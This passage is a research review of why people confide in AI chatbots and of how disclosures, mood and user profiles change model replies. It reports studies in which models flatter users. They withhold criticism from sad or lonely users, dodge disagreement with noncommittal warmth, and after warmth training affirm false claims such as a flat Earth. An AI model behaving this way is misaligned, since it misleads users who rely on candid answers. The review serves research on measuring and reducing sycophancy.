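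How many people confide in this way is uncertain. The Elon survey's figure is equivalent to about one in ten American internet users. In Verasight's poll of 353 Americans, *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people* (2025), 32% had confided something to an AI in the past month that they hadn't told the people close to them. The sample was small, with a margin of error of almost seven points, but wording probably accounts for more of the gap. The things people *wouldn't* tell their friends are far fewer than the things they *haven't* told them, which include things that merely haven't come up.

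The most direct challenge to the safety explanation comes from a medical study. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Each person imagined either a doctor in the room, a doctor typing online or a chatbot, all following the same script. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with the doctor in the room, 4.23 with the online doctor and 3.85 with the chatbot, and people felt no less inhibited with the chatbot. If people value a listener who can't judge them, the chatbot should have done well, because few symptoms carry more stigma than hallucinations.

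The online doctor and the chatbot did not differ significantly, but the comparison is less clear because many people in the online doctor's group thought they had been dealing with a machine. They rated their agreement that it was a machine at 5.1 out of seven, against 5.9 in the chatbot group. Everyone was also predicting what they would do in an imagined situation, and people may be poor judges of that. But the result makes sense if patients confide in order to get help. Someone who hears voices may accept some embarrassment because a doctor can treat them. A therapist's power to act also explains why the survey respondent with bipolar disorder had the opposite preference.

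### Human names and faces

If closeness drives disclosure, people should disclose more to a chatbot that seems more human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small test by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues. Each of 22 adults chatted with two partners about health, work, social life and personal goals. The researchers introduced one partner as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant, but both were the same scripted chatbot. People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found Sam more comforting.

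Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, concludes that the introduction was enough to make people respond more sociably even if they didn't believe it. Participants may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, or they may have felt it was rude to give a short answer to someone introduced with a name and a job.

Longer answers are not necessarily more intimate. People expressed stronger emotions to D12 than to Sam, and rated D12 as slightly friendlier. The students in Kleinert and colleagues' study also wrote less when they thought they were writing to an AI, but what they wrote was just as personal. In both experiments, people put more effort into writing to a supposed human without confiding anything more private. The topics may also make a difference, because having a listener who can't judge matters more when the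 answer is shameful. Few people have much to hide about their goals, whereas Ellie asked what people felt guilty about.

An earlier experiment found no effect of the label. In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner asked people to discuss either their feelings about something that concerned them or their schedule for the day. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. A person wrote all the replies, because chatbots at the time could not respond well enough. Ho's summary in Public Health Post, *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, reports that people disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot and felt equally understood.

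This finding counts against the strong version of either explanation. The chatbot label should have made people disclose less if they needed to feel close to a human, and more if they needed to be free of human judgment. But *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article on the ethics of AI empathy, reports that the experiment had only 98 participants. With about 49 people under each label, it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on fear of judgment in the Ellie study.

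A body makes an AI seem more human than a name does. Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026), in *If I Can See You*, asked 17 people who were close to an AI companion to imagine seeing it through mixed-reality glasses, which overlay digital figures on the wearer's surroundings. For three weeks, participants kept a diary of situations in which they might want their companion there. The researchers then edited the companion into participants' own photographs and interviewed them about the pictures. Several expected to confide more. One said that "everyone wants to share more information with a real friend" than with a voice on a phone, and another thought that seeing and hearing the companion would draw out secrets.

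The interviews also suggest how a body could make people feel less safe. One woman was happy to text her companion from the bathtub but would never want it to appear beside her there. She also disliked telling people that she talked to AIs, and a visible companion would make that hard to hide. Others worried that bystanders might question the companion about them. A body could therefore increase both closeness and the risk of judgment. This is all speculation by people who had never used such a product. They finished by ranking a list of ethical risks that the researchers had prepared. The list included privacy, so it may have prompted some of the talk about secrets.

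Experiments that gave the AI a visible face give less support to the closeness explanation. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, summarizes a counseling experiment in which people disclosed less to a chatbot when its interface included a visual cue, particularly if the chatbot had an introverted personality. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, gave 193 students a short scripted session with an AI counselor that looked either human or mechanical. When the counselor looked mechanical, students felt the most intimacy if it disclosed a little about itself and less if it disclosed deep emotions. When it looked human, intimacy generally rose with the depth of its disclosures. A human appearance can evidently make an AI's deeper disclosures more welcome, but Jang and colleagues didn't measure what the students disclosed in return.

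### Feeling safe and feeling understood

People may want a listener who is warm and also can't judge them. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) tried to separate the effects of warmth and freedom from judgment by comparing Ellie, a virtual interviewer, with an anonymous form. Both offered anonymity, but only Ellie made small talk, asked follow-up questions and expressed sympathy. The first study involved 24 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Each answered questions about three core symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder on the official military health form, on an anonymous version of it, and in conversation with Ellie.

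The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous form and 0.79 to the interviewer. Soldiers have good reason to be careful on the official form, which goes into their military record and could affect their careers. Anonymity alone hardly changed their answers, although earlier research with much larger samples found that it made a big difference.

A second study, with 126 service members and veterans, found a smaller gap, which chance could explain: people reported 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form. The gap was clear only among people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.53 to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. Lucas and colleagues credit rapport, but the form required a yes or no, while the interviewer invited people to talk. Someone who would tick "no" for nightmares might well describe a bad dream when asked about one.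 Everyone also filled in the anonymous form first, so they had longer to think about the questions before the interview. Rapport may have helped, but these studies can't show how much.

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, compared the two kinds of appeal more directly. They started from the observation that people will tell a stranger on a train what they wouldn't tell a colleague, because they don't expect to meet the stranger again. Participants chatted online with a bot on two days. For some, the bot called itself a "friendly stranger" who would forget everything. For others, it called itself a "friendly companion" who would remember them, and their previous chat appeared on the screen. One conversation covered loneliness and lost relationships, and the other covered books, music and cooking.

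When the bot asked about loneliness on the first day, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion. Some found the companion intrusive when it asked about painful subjects before any rapport had developed. When the bot began with books and cooking instead, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed the companion more and were more eager to continue. These results fit Altman and Taylor's theory that disclosure deepens in stages, though they also suggest that people can skip the stages when the listener will forget the conversation.

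Beliefs about the bot's capacity for emotion also mattered, but in both directions. They encouraged some people to disclose more deeply and discouraged others. Both reactions are reasonable, since a listener with feelings could understand you but could also think badly of you. Unfortunately, Cox and colleagues can't tell us how much anyone actually confided. They asked about comfort and enjoyment and counted words, but they did not read the conversations. (They did keep them, including those with the bot that had promised to forget.)

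Some users feel both close to a chatbot and unjudged by it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review from relationship science, discusses "dual consciousness", in which people know that a chatbot can't care about them but still feel connected to it. They can take comfort from a sympathetic reply without worrying about what the chatbot thinks of them.

Together, the experiments suggest that people start confiding because they feel safe from judgment. Strangers told Ellie about their regrets within a single interview, and some survey respondents share suicidal thoughts with a chatbot they feel no relationship with. Closeness may explain why people keep confiding and share more personal things, but testing that requires following them over time.

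### Which comes first?

Early research on Replika seems to support the closeness explanation. *Replika in the Metaverse* recounts a study by Skjuve and colleagues, who found that 18 users' relationships with Replika began superficially and became more emotional as trust and disclosure grew. Because the two grew together, the users' accounts don't show which came first. The sample also consisted of people who had formed a friendship with Replika, so it would have missed anyone who found it dull and left before the relationship could deepen.

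A 2021 experiment by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis found the reverse. They assigned 118 people to chat seven times over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that ran on handwritten rules. Participants rated the interaction lower over time and felt little friendship toward Mitsuku, probably because the novelty wore off and they noticed how limited it was. Lee's journaling students, by contrast, felt closer to their most open chatbot after three weeks. More time together builds closeness only if the conversation remains worth having, and today's models are much better at keeping it so than Mitsuku was.

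Novelty complicates every short study. In the first week, people may disclose a lot to test what the machine can do, or very little because they don't trust it yet. *How AI Companionship Develops* suggests that first impressions take a few weeks to settle. It followed 110 people who already had AI companions as they chatted once a week for four weeks with a plain new chatbot. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Their feelings about their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one, so some of the closeness must have come from habits and expectations they brought with them rather than from anything they had told the new bot. However, about a quarter of those who started dropped out, and those who stayed may have been easier to please.

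Across all users, interest in confiding shows little sign of fading. OpenAI told Newsday that "self-expression", a category that includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9% of ChatGPT messages. Existing users may be opening up, or new users may be arriving with personal problems, but the total doesn't show which.

In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Most of the relationships followed a similar course. They began when people lacked support from others, faced pressure in daily life or wanted to explore a fantasy, and they deepened because the intimacy demanded little of them and was always available. They ended when the AI lost continuity or no longer seemed enough, though many people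 later came back. On this account, need comes first, and low demands and constant availability explain much of what the closeness explanation attributes to the bond.

The order of events is hard to recover from memory, however, particularly for the ten participants whose relationships were ongoing. The researchers also invited people to annotate screenshots from their chat history, which is better evidence than memory alone. One suggested caption read "When we talked about ... I realized the relationship had changed". Participants were free to rewrite it, but the wording implies that the conversation came before the change.

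Surveys have the same problem. If people who feel close to an AI also tell it more, closeness might have led them to confide, or confiding might have made them feel close. Loneliness might also have caused both, without either affecting the other. Surveying the same people every week helps, because researchers can test whether closeness this week predicts disclosure next week among people who are disclosing equally now. But the results can still mislead. Someone might cling to a chatbot right after a breakup and only talk about what happened a week later, which would look as though closeness had caused the disclosure.

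Randomized experiments are more reliable, and they show that confiding can produce closeness, at least when the listener responds well. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk about their feelings or describe their schedule, and those who talked about their feelings felt warmer toward their partner afterward. It made no difference whether they thought the partner was a chatbot. Answering Aron's personal questions also made strangers feel closer. There is less evidence that closeness produces deeper confiding. The closest evidence is from Cox and colleagues, who showed only that an easy first conversation makes people more comfortable with a companion that remembers them.

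Closeness and confiding may strengthen each other. To find out, researchers could randomly assign new users to discuss either private or practical matters with a chatbot, and separately vary how warm the chatbot is. If closeness matters, users should confide more deeply in the warm chatbot after a month, including those who began with practical topics. If not being judged is enough, they should confide about as deeply in the cold one.

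Closeness might also make people *less* candid. Gratch and colleagues mention research by Vardoulakis in which patients talked repeatedly with either a virtual human or a text-based system. Over time, those with the virtual human gave more answers meant to make themselves look good, while those with the text system gave fewer. This is only one finding, but it is plausible because we usually care more about the opinions of people we like. In the Elon survey, 17% of users said they often or sometimes feel judged after talking to an AI. If these are the more attached users, a companion could lose the advantage of seeming nonjudgmental as people grow close to it.

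## Does a model answer differently once a user has confided in it?

A model answers from its context, so what a user confides is bound to affect some later answers. Often it should, as when someone who has mentioned a nut allergy later asks for recipes. The worry is about changes that the disclosure doesn't justify. If a man says he is lonely and then describes cheating a colleague, his loneliness may call for a gentler reply, but it has no bearing on whether he cheated.

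Researchers test this by keeping the user's latest message the same and changing the context around it. In recent experiments they varied how much the user had confided earlier, the user's mood, and what a profile of the user contained. The experiments produced too many replies for people to read, so other language models graded most of them. Where researchers compared these grades with people's, the two usually agreed, but a grader may miss the same things as the models it grades.

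### After a run of confidences

Kwok and colleagues varied how deeply the user had confided earlier in the conversation. A language model played 42 invented users, each combining one of six topics, such as work or family, with one of seven vulnerabilities, such as shame or a fear of abandonment. These users talked with four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some conversations moved gradually from public information to emotional vulnerability, the deepest level, while others were at that level from the first message to the last. The researchers then added the same message to the end of both and compared the replies. They also compared conversations that began deep and grew shallow with ones that stayed shallow.

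They scored the replies on 26 measures from three benchmarks. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, or whether a reply validates the user's feelings, uses indirect language, and accepts the user's framing (the assumptions in their account). INTIMA distinguishes replies that reinforce companionship (e.g. by encouraging the user to keep talking) from replies that maintain boundaries (e.g. by directing the user to a person for help). AnthroBench measures humanlike behavior, such as claiming emotions or building a relationship. A high score is not always a fault, since a frightened user may need some validation.

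The researchers made 832 comparisons across four models, 26 measures, four depths for the final message and two pairs of histories. The replies differed significantly in 119 comparisons (14.3%), and the statistical correction should leave only a few false positives among them. The percentage doesn't measure how large the differences were. Nearly half of the conversations that changed in depth contained a message that missed its intended level. When the researchers dropped all of these conversations, 79 comparisons (9.5%) still differed significantly, though the smaller sample would also have hidden some real differences.

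The history most affected whether a model accepted the user's framing, which differed in 18 of 32 comparisons. It had no detectable effect on some other measures, such as claims to have a body. The effect also varied by model, with differences in about a quarter of the comparisons for Qwen3-32B but only 5% for Phi-4.

In one example, a user mentioned focusing on work and climbing. Qwen3-32B called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy" after a conversation that had deepened gradually, but a "shield" against what the user was "really" feeling after one that had been deep throughout. In this case, the longer run of confidences led the model to challenge the user more. Only the earlier messages suggested a shield, and the user might have found the remark perceptive or presumptuous. The 119 differences go in both directions, so they show that confiding affects the answer,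 but not that it makes a model more sycophantic.

Kwok and colleagues then tested which feature of the conversation history changed the replies. The depth of the deepest message, its position in the conversation, and the order of the messages made almost no difference. Replies differed in 85 of 416 comparisons between conversations with a long run of the deepest messages and conversations with none. The researchers attribute this to accumulated exposure, but those conversations differed in both the depth and the number of confidences, so the experiment can't separate the two. When the researchers raised the average depth but left the deepest message unchanged, only 10 of 1,248 comparisons differed. The simplest reading is that later answers change after a series of painful admissions but hardly at all after a single one amid small talk.

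Confiding in a model continues to affect its replies after the user stops. In another test, users worked up to the deepest level of disclosure and then sent four shallow messages. At the deepest point, the models' replies differed from those in an all-shallow conversation in 38 ways. Thirty of these differences were still detectable four messages later, and the median difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

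One of these users told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project, then moved on to schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user later needed to find the project's grading rubric, the reply included "If searching starts another panic attack, stop, ground yourself". A friend might say that once, but it would become tiresome with every practical question. The researchers don't know whether users would find such reminders attentive or unnecessary.

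People seem to respond differently from models when someone confides in them. Kwok and colleagues compared eight models with the human supporters in ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations. All eight validated, agreed and expressed empathy more than the people did, whether the user was opening up or pulling back. The researchers also compared how acceptance of the user's framing rose and fell over a conversation. Three models differed from the human pattern as users opened up, and all eight did as users pulled back.

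In one human conversation, the supporter called the fear of failing a test an "Absolutely valid reason for anxiety". When the person turned to the result itself, the supporter asked, "What was your score?" GPT-4.1 instead became more sympathetic as it talked with a user who was planning a loft on a tight budget. Before the user's deepest disclosure, it praised the user's frugality as a smart move. Afterward, it responded to a similar remark about money by sympathizing and telling the user not to lose heart. The comparison is rough because the people were helping real strangers, while the models were answering invented users about other subjects. Still, it suggests that models are slower than people to notice when someone wants to change the subject.

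### One verdict for a stranger, another for the user

The history in those conversations contained facts as well as feelings, and some of the facts may have justified a different answer. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, kept the facts the same. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They first asked seven models to comment on "the narrator's actions", so that each post appeared to be about someone else. They then sent each model the same posts with no instructions, as if the user had written them.

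In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as someone who had been a jerk in college, kept quiet about it, and pushed the other jurors during deliberations. The defendant got 18 years. When the researchers asked about "the narrator", a model called the conduct highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the juror was the user, the model suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When the context also mentioned that the user had been feeling sad, the model remarked instead on how the juror had kept their cool.

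The models withheld many of their criticisms when addressing the person concerned, from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. They rarely shifted the other way. Claude was the harshest to begin with, faulting 94% of the narrators, so it still faulted about 68% of users. Llama faulted 87.5% of narrators but a little under half of users.

Part of this gap may come from the instructions. The researchers asked for an opinion of the narrator, but made no request when the post came from the user. The juror's post, as printed, contains no question either, and a model can reasonably respond to a story without judging it when no one has asked for a judgment.

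The tests of mood avoid this problem because they kept the user's post the same and changed only the information about the user's feelings. That information appeared either in the model's instructions, where a memory feature might put it, or in an earlier message from the user, such as "I've been feeling sad lately." When it was in the instructions, loneliness raised the share of criticisms withheld by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and distress by 10.3. A model that withheld 35 of every 100 criticisms from a user of unknown mood would withhold about 48 from a lonely one.

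Li and colleagues conclude that a user's feelings signal vulnerability, which suppresses criticism when people may need it most. But joy raised the share too, by 7.8 points, so more than half of the effect of loneliness may come from mentioning any feeling at all. It would have helped to include a personal remark without any feeling, such as that the user had just moved house.

The effect also depended on whether the model's instructions described the user's mood or the user stated it. Claude changed little when the mood was in its instructions, but it withheld 16 points more criticism when the user told it they were distressed. GPT-4o changed little either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the most. When the mood was in its instructions, it withheld 17 to 25 points more criticism for each of the seven feelings tested.

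### Evasive sycophancy

A model can also be sycophantic without agreeing. Li and colleagues use the term evasive sycophancy for replies that avoid disagreement by taking no position. They saw it most clearly in replies to 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. The models almost never went from disagreeing with an opinion to endorsing it, whatever the user's mood. With sad, lonely, distressed or angry users, they more often stopped taking a position. When the user was angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no position rose by 63 percentage points, but this figure is based on few posts because GPT-4o initially disagreed with fewer than 10% of the opinions.

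The researchers read a sample of these replies and found several ways of dodging. Some replies addressed only the least disputed part of the post, such as those that answered complaints of hypocrisy between political groups with "online discussions can become heated". Gemini tended to restate the opinion and add that the issue was complex. DeepSeek often turned to how the user must be feeling, and GPT-5 asked open-ended questions that changed the subject.

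Replies that took no position expressed the strongest empathy, but the emotions in them matched the user's own least well. The evasion is hard for the user to detect because the reply is warm and seems balanced, and the user never sees the criticism the model would have made of a stranger.

Sidestepping an argument can be considerate. A friend might let a dubious opinion pass when someone is upset and bring it up another day. Li and colleagues collected only one reply to each post, so their results can't show whether a model would bring the opinion up later.

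### What a profile of the user adds

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to test how a memory profile changes a model's answers. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each adapted from a Reddit post whose author the forum had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

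The same dilemmas appeared alone, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies without context, then the change in percentage points when context was added.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
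| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |

The share of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault rose by 45 points, from 30% to roughly 75%. The results for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, suggest that such an increase is not inevitable.

Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize the answer, which came with the profile, may have had more influence than the information about the student. The result therefore may not mean that models are more lenient with people they have come to know. Much of the information was also not confidential. The students had asked about coursework, writing, travel and car repairs, though some had also discussed their emotional well-being. The students' ratings of how well two of the models had understood their personality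 made no significant difference to how often the models excused them.

The model's understanding of the user did matter in a separate test on politics. The same two models explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Having the student's conversations in context made no significant difference by itself. The explanations moved toward the student's views only when the model could infer what those views were. A model therefore needs some information about a user's opinions to echo them, although it can excuse a user without having much information about that person.

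Jain and colleagues relied on a forum's verdict that the user was wrong. In other situations the user may be right, and agreeing is correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They created 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that suited a particular invented user, and labeled how well founded each claim was. A reply failed only if it went along with a claim that called for correction or doubt. Fourteen models answered the messages with different material in their context.

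Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points. All 14 models got worse, but the size of the increase varied widely. It was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers designed the messages to tempt a model into agreeing, so the increase would probably be much smaller with ordinary messages.

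A profile of somebody else made little difference, so profile-like text alone is not enough to lower a model's standards. The user's own profile may matter because it makes their claim seem more natural, since the researchers had tailored each message to its invented author. That profile lowered the models' standards as much when the stakes for the user were high as when they were medium.

Failure rates varied more with how open the user seemed to disagreement than with the profile. Without a profile, models failed on 34% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement and on 14% of those in which the user seemed open to it. That gap is nearly three times the effect of the profile, but it comes from comparing different messages, whereas the profile test kept the message the same.

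### Is it just the amount of text?

In a test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, personal conversation raised a model's failures, and the length of the history did not explain the increase. Inserting 32,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) of questions and answers on math, science and coding lowered failures slightly, by 1.45 points. Conversations of the same length with an invented user raised failures by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when a different user sent the final message.

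In contrast, Jain and colleagues found that sycophancy rose even when the context contained nothing about the student. They filled it with artificial conversations about factual questions and writing tasks, and sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figure is less reliable than the other two, because the researchers had to exclude more than half of the contexts after they made the model produce nonsense.

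The added text was about equally long in both experiments, so length can't explain the disagreement, but content might. A long series of math and coding answers could encourage a model to keep correcting errors, whereas helpful chat about someone's writing could encourage it to keep pleasing the user. The two teams also asked different questions and defined failure differently. For now, technical text seems to add no sycophancy, but it is too early to say the same of all impersonal text.

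A profile also has less effect when other material follows it. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, its added effect fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 when the technical text came between the profile and the message. It fell to 1.82 when a long conversation with the same invented user came there instead, perhaps because the conversation had already supplied much of what the profile contained.

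### Softer in tone, firmer in substance

Personal information does not always make a model more compliant. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models the same questions with and without a description of the user. They built the descriptions from randomly chosen traits, such as age, education and personality. Another model then read each pair of replies and picked the one that showed more of a given behavior, such as validating the user's feelings. If the description had no effect, the judging model would pick the personalized reply about half the time.

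When users asked for personal advice, the personalized reply was more validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%. The models used the description to suggest another way of seeing the problem, so their replies were both gentler and more challenging. When users described a moral conflict, the models' tone softened similarly, but the blame they assigned to the user hardly changed. In debates, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in about 70% of pairs.

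Kelley and Riedl attribute this pattern to the model's role. An adviser is supposed to challenge people, whereas a peer tries to get along with them, and personal details strengthen whichever role the model is in. This is plausible, but the advice result may have a simpler cause. The researchers had cut each request down to its central question, so a model had only the description to base a different interpretation on. The description might add much less if the model already had the user's full story.

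The finding on blame seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, who found large increases in sycophancy using dilemmas from the same forum. The difference is probably due to the profiles. Jain and colleagues drew theirs from the student's own conversations and included an instruction to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl used random descriptions with no such instruction. The mismatched profiles in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues were also unrelated to the user's message and had little effect.

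In the debate test, Kelley and Riedl checked whether any extra text would have the same effect. Neutral text had no effect on one model, Qwen3 235B, but basic facts about the user, such as age and education, were enough to make it more open to the user's view. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the mood effect in Li and colleagues' experiment came from giving the model personal information of any kind.

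The same model also defended a position through ten rounds of argument against a second copy of itself, which played the user. Knowing the user's traits did not make the model give way significantly more often, but it did give way more often when the user argued from personal experience, which the second copy invented to fit those traits. The same thing happened when the model was supposed to keep the user to a long-term goal and the user wanted something easier. This is only one model arguing with itself, but it suggests that what a user confides has the most influence when the user offers it as a reason.

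### When adapting is good care

Kelley and Riedl argue that personalization should ideally change how a model treats a user's feelings but not what it concludes. That rule works well for the juror, whose sadness calls for a kinder reply but doesn't make the conduct any more acceptable. It is too strict for some other confidences, which can contain facts that should change the model's answer. If a user who has described an eating disorder asks for a fasting plan, the model needs to give different advice, because the usual advice would be dangerous even in a softer tone.

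A better test is whether the model could openly give what the user confided as the reason for its answer. It could reasonably say "You've had panic attacks, so leave yourself more time," but not "You've been lonely, so it was fine to mislead the court." The test also covers cases where caring for the user means pushing back harder. Someone who has confided a drinking problem and now says that one glass won't hurt should get more resistance than a stranger would.

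Good care can also depend on timing. A recently bereaved person may need comfort before criticism, but the criticism should still come eventually. When someone moves from a painful subject to a practical one, the kindest response is often to follow, as the supporter did by asking about the test score. A model should still return to the painful subject if the new question touches on a real danger.

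Some benchmarks can't distinguish this kind of care from sycophancy. ELEPHANT counts any emotional validation toward sycophancy, so a model that comforted only the people who needed comfort would still score worse than one that comforted nobody. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built is better because it measures whether agreement was appropriate. But someone still has to decide what was appropriate, and that is hardest in the private matters that people confide.

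### Friendship itself

These experiments varied what users had disclosed, how they felt, or which facts the model had about them, but none varied friendship itself. A model can have a long profile of someone who has never written anything warm to it, and a user can joke with a chatbot every evening without confiding anything.

Users can also grow closer to a model whether or not it stores facts about them. *Tailored to you* (2026) measured how close people felt to a model over repeated sessions with one of three versions: one with memory, one that drew on a survey, and an ordinary one. Closeness rose in all three groups, and neither memory nor the survey made a significant difference. If remembering users' details doesn't make them feel closer, adding those details to the context is a poor substitute for testing closeness.

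To test whether friendliness itself changes a model's answers, researchers would have to keep the disclosed facts the same. One user could chat, joke and thank the model over many messages, while another gave it the same information curtly, and both could then ask the same question. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) describes part of a method, in which one model was instructed to build rapport with another by starting with friendly small talk. Researchers could have the friendly user start the same way, then have both users describe the same wrongdoing. Comparing the replies would show whether the model is more lenient with the friendly user.

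## Why does closeness change what a model does?

People go easy on their friends partly because they are fond of them. A language model can show the same pattern without fondness, because the text it learns from includes many examples of people being gentle with someone they care about. Training on that text adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text.

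One explanation is that companies train models to sound warm, which makes them less accurate. Another is that training gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user. Researchers have also found that emotional conversations can cause persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from the assistant character its developers trained it to keep. These explanations all concern word probabilities, scores and patterns of numbers inside the model, so they would hold whether or not the model feels anything.

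### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model friendlier also makes it less reliable. They took 1,617 real conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They told GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, write as if to a trusted friend, and suggest "ongoing rapport", according to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

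The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, training them further to make such replies more likely. The models, all from 2024, ranged from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. To check that the training had worked, they used another language model to estimate whether each new reply was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

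The original and warm models then answered questions with known answers. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

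The researchers also gave each question an extra sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship to the model, or how much depended on the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added sentence | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.43 |
| Emotion, average | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Stakes, average | 7.42 |
| Relationship to the model, average | 6.55 |
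| Admiration or deference | 5.24 |

Users' sadness increased the accuracy loss from warmth training by 60%. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and neither did a statement that the user felt close to the model. But a single sentence about closeness is a poor substitute for a long friendship, and the questions were factual rather than personal.

Warm models were also more likely to accept a user's mistake. When users included a wrong answer they believed in the question, warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user who has been feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

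Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the warmth itself caused the extra errors. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and math, apart from a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models' replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, the gap in error rates was still 6.99 points.

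GPT-4o may have blurred some corrections while making the replies warmer, which would have taught the models to be vague. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. But when they instructed three of the original models to be warm, without any training, errors still tended to rise, though by less and not in every case. That test used no rewritten replies, so bad examples can't be the whole explanation.

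Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn the link between warmth and evasion from people, who soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. If warm words and evasions often occur together in human writing, training a model to sound warmer could make it more evasive. They also suggest that the people who rate replies during training may prefer warmth to correctness.

### What training rewards

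After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on judgments of its replies. People pick the best of two or more replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones they picked. A popular theory of sycophancy is that people prefer to hear that they are right, so training on their choices teaches models to agree with them.

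Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested user profiles and also looked for this preference in three datasets of people's choices between AI replies. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked paid workers to pick the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who use its website, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. A language model rated every reply on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The researchers then counted how often the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one.

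| Data | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5% |

People weakly preferred agreement, and much of that preference was reasonable because the user was right. They had an even weaker preference for agreement that the grader rated inappropriate, with gaps of 0.1 to 2.3 points. Grades from two other models also showed that people favored the more agreeable reply, although the three models often graded the same reply differently.

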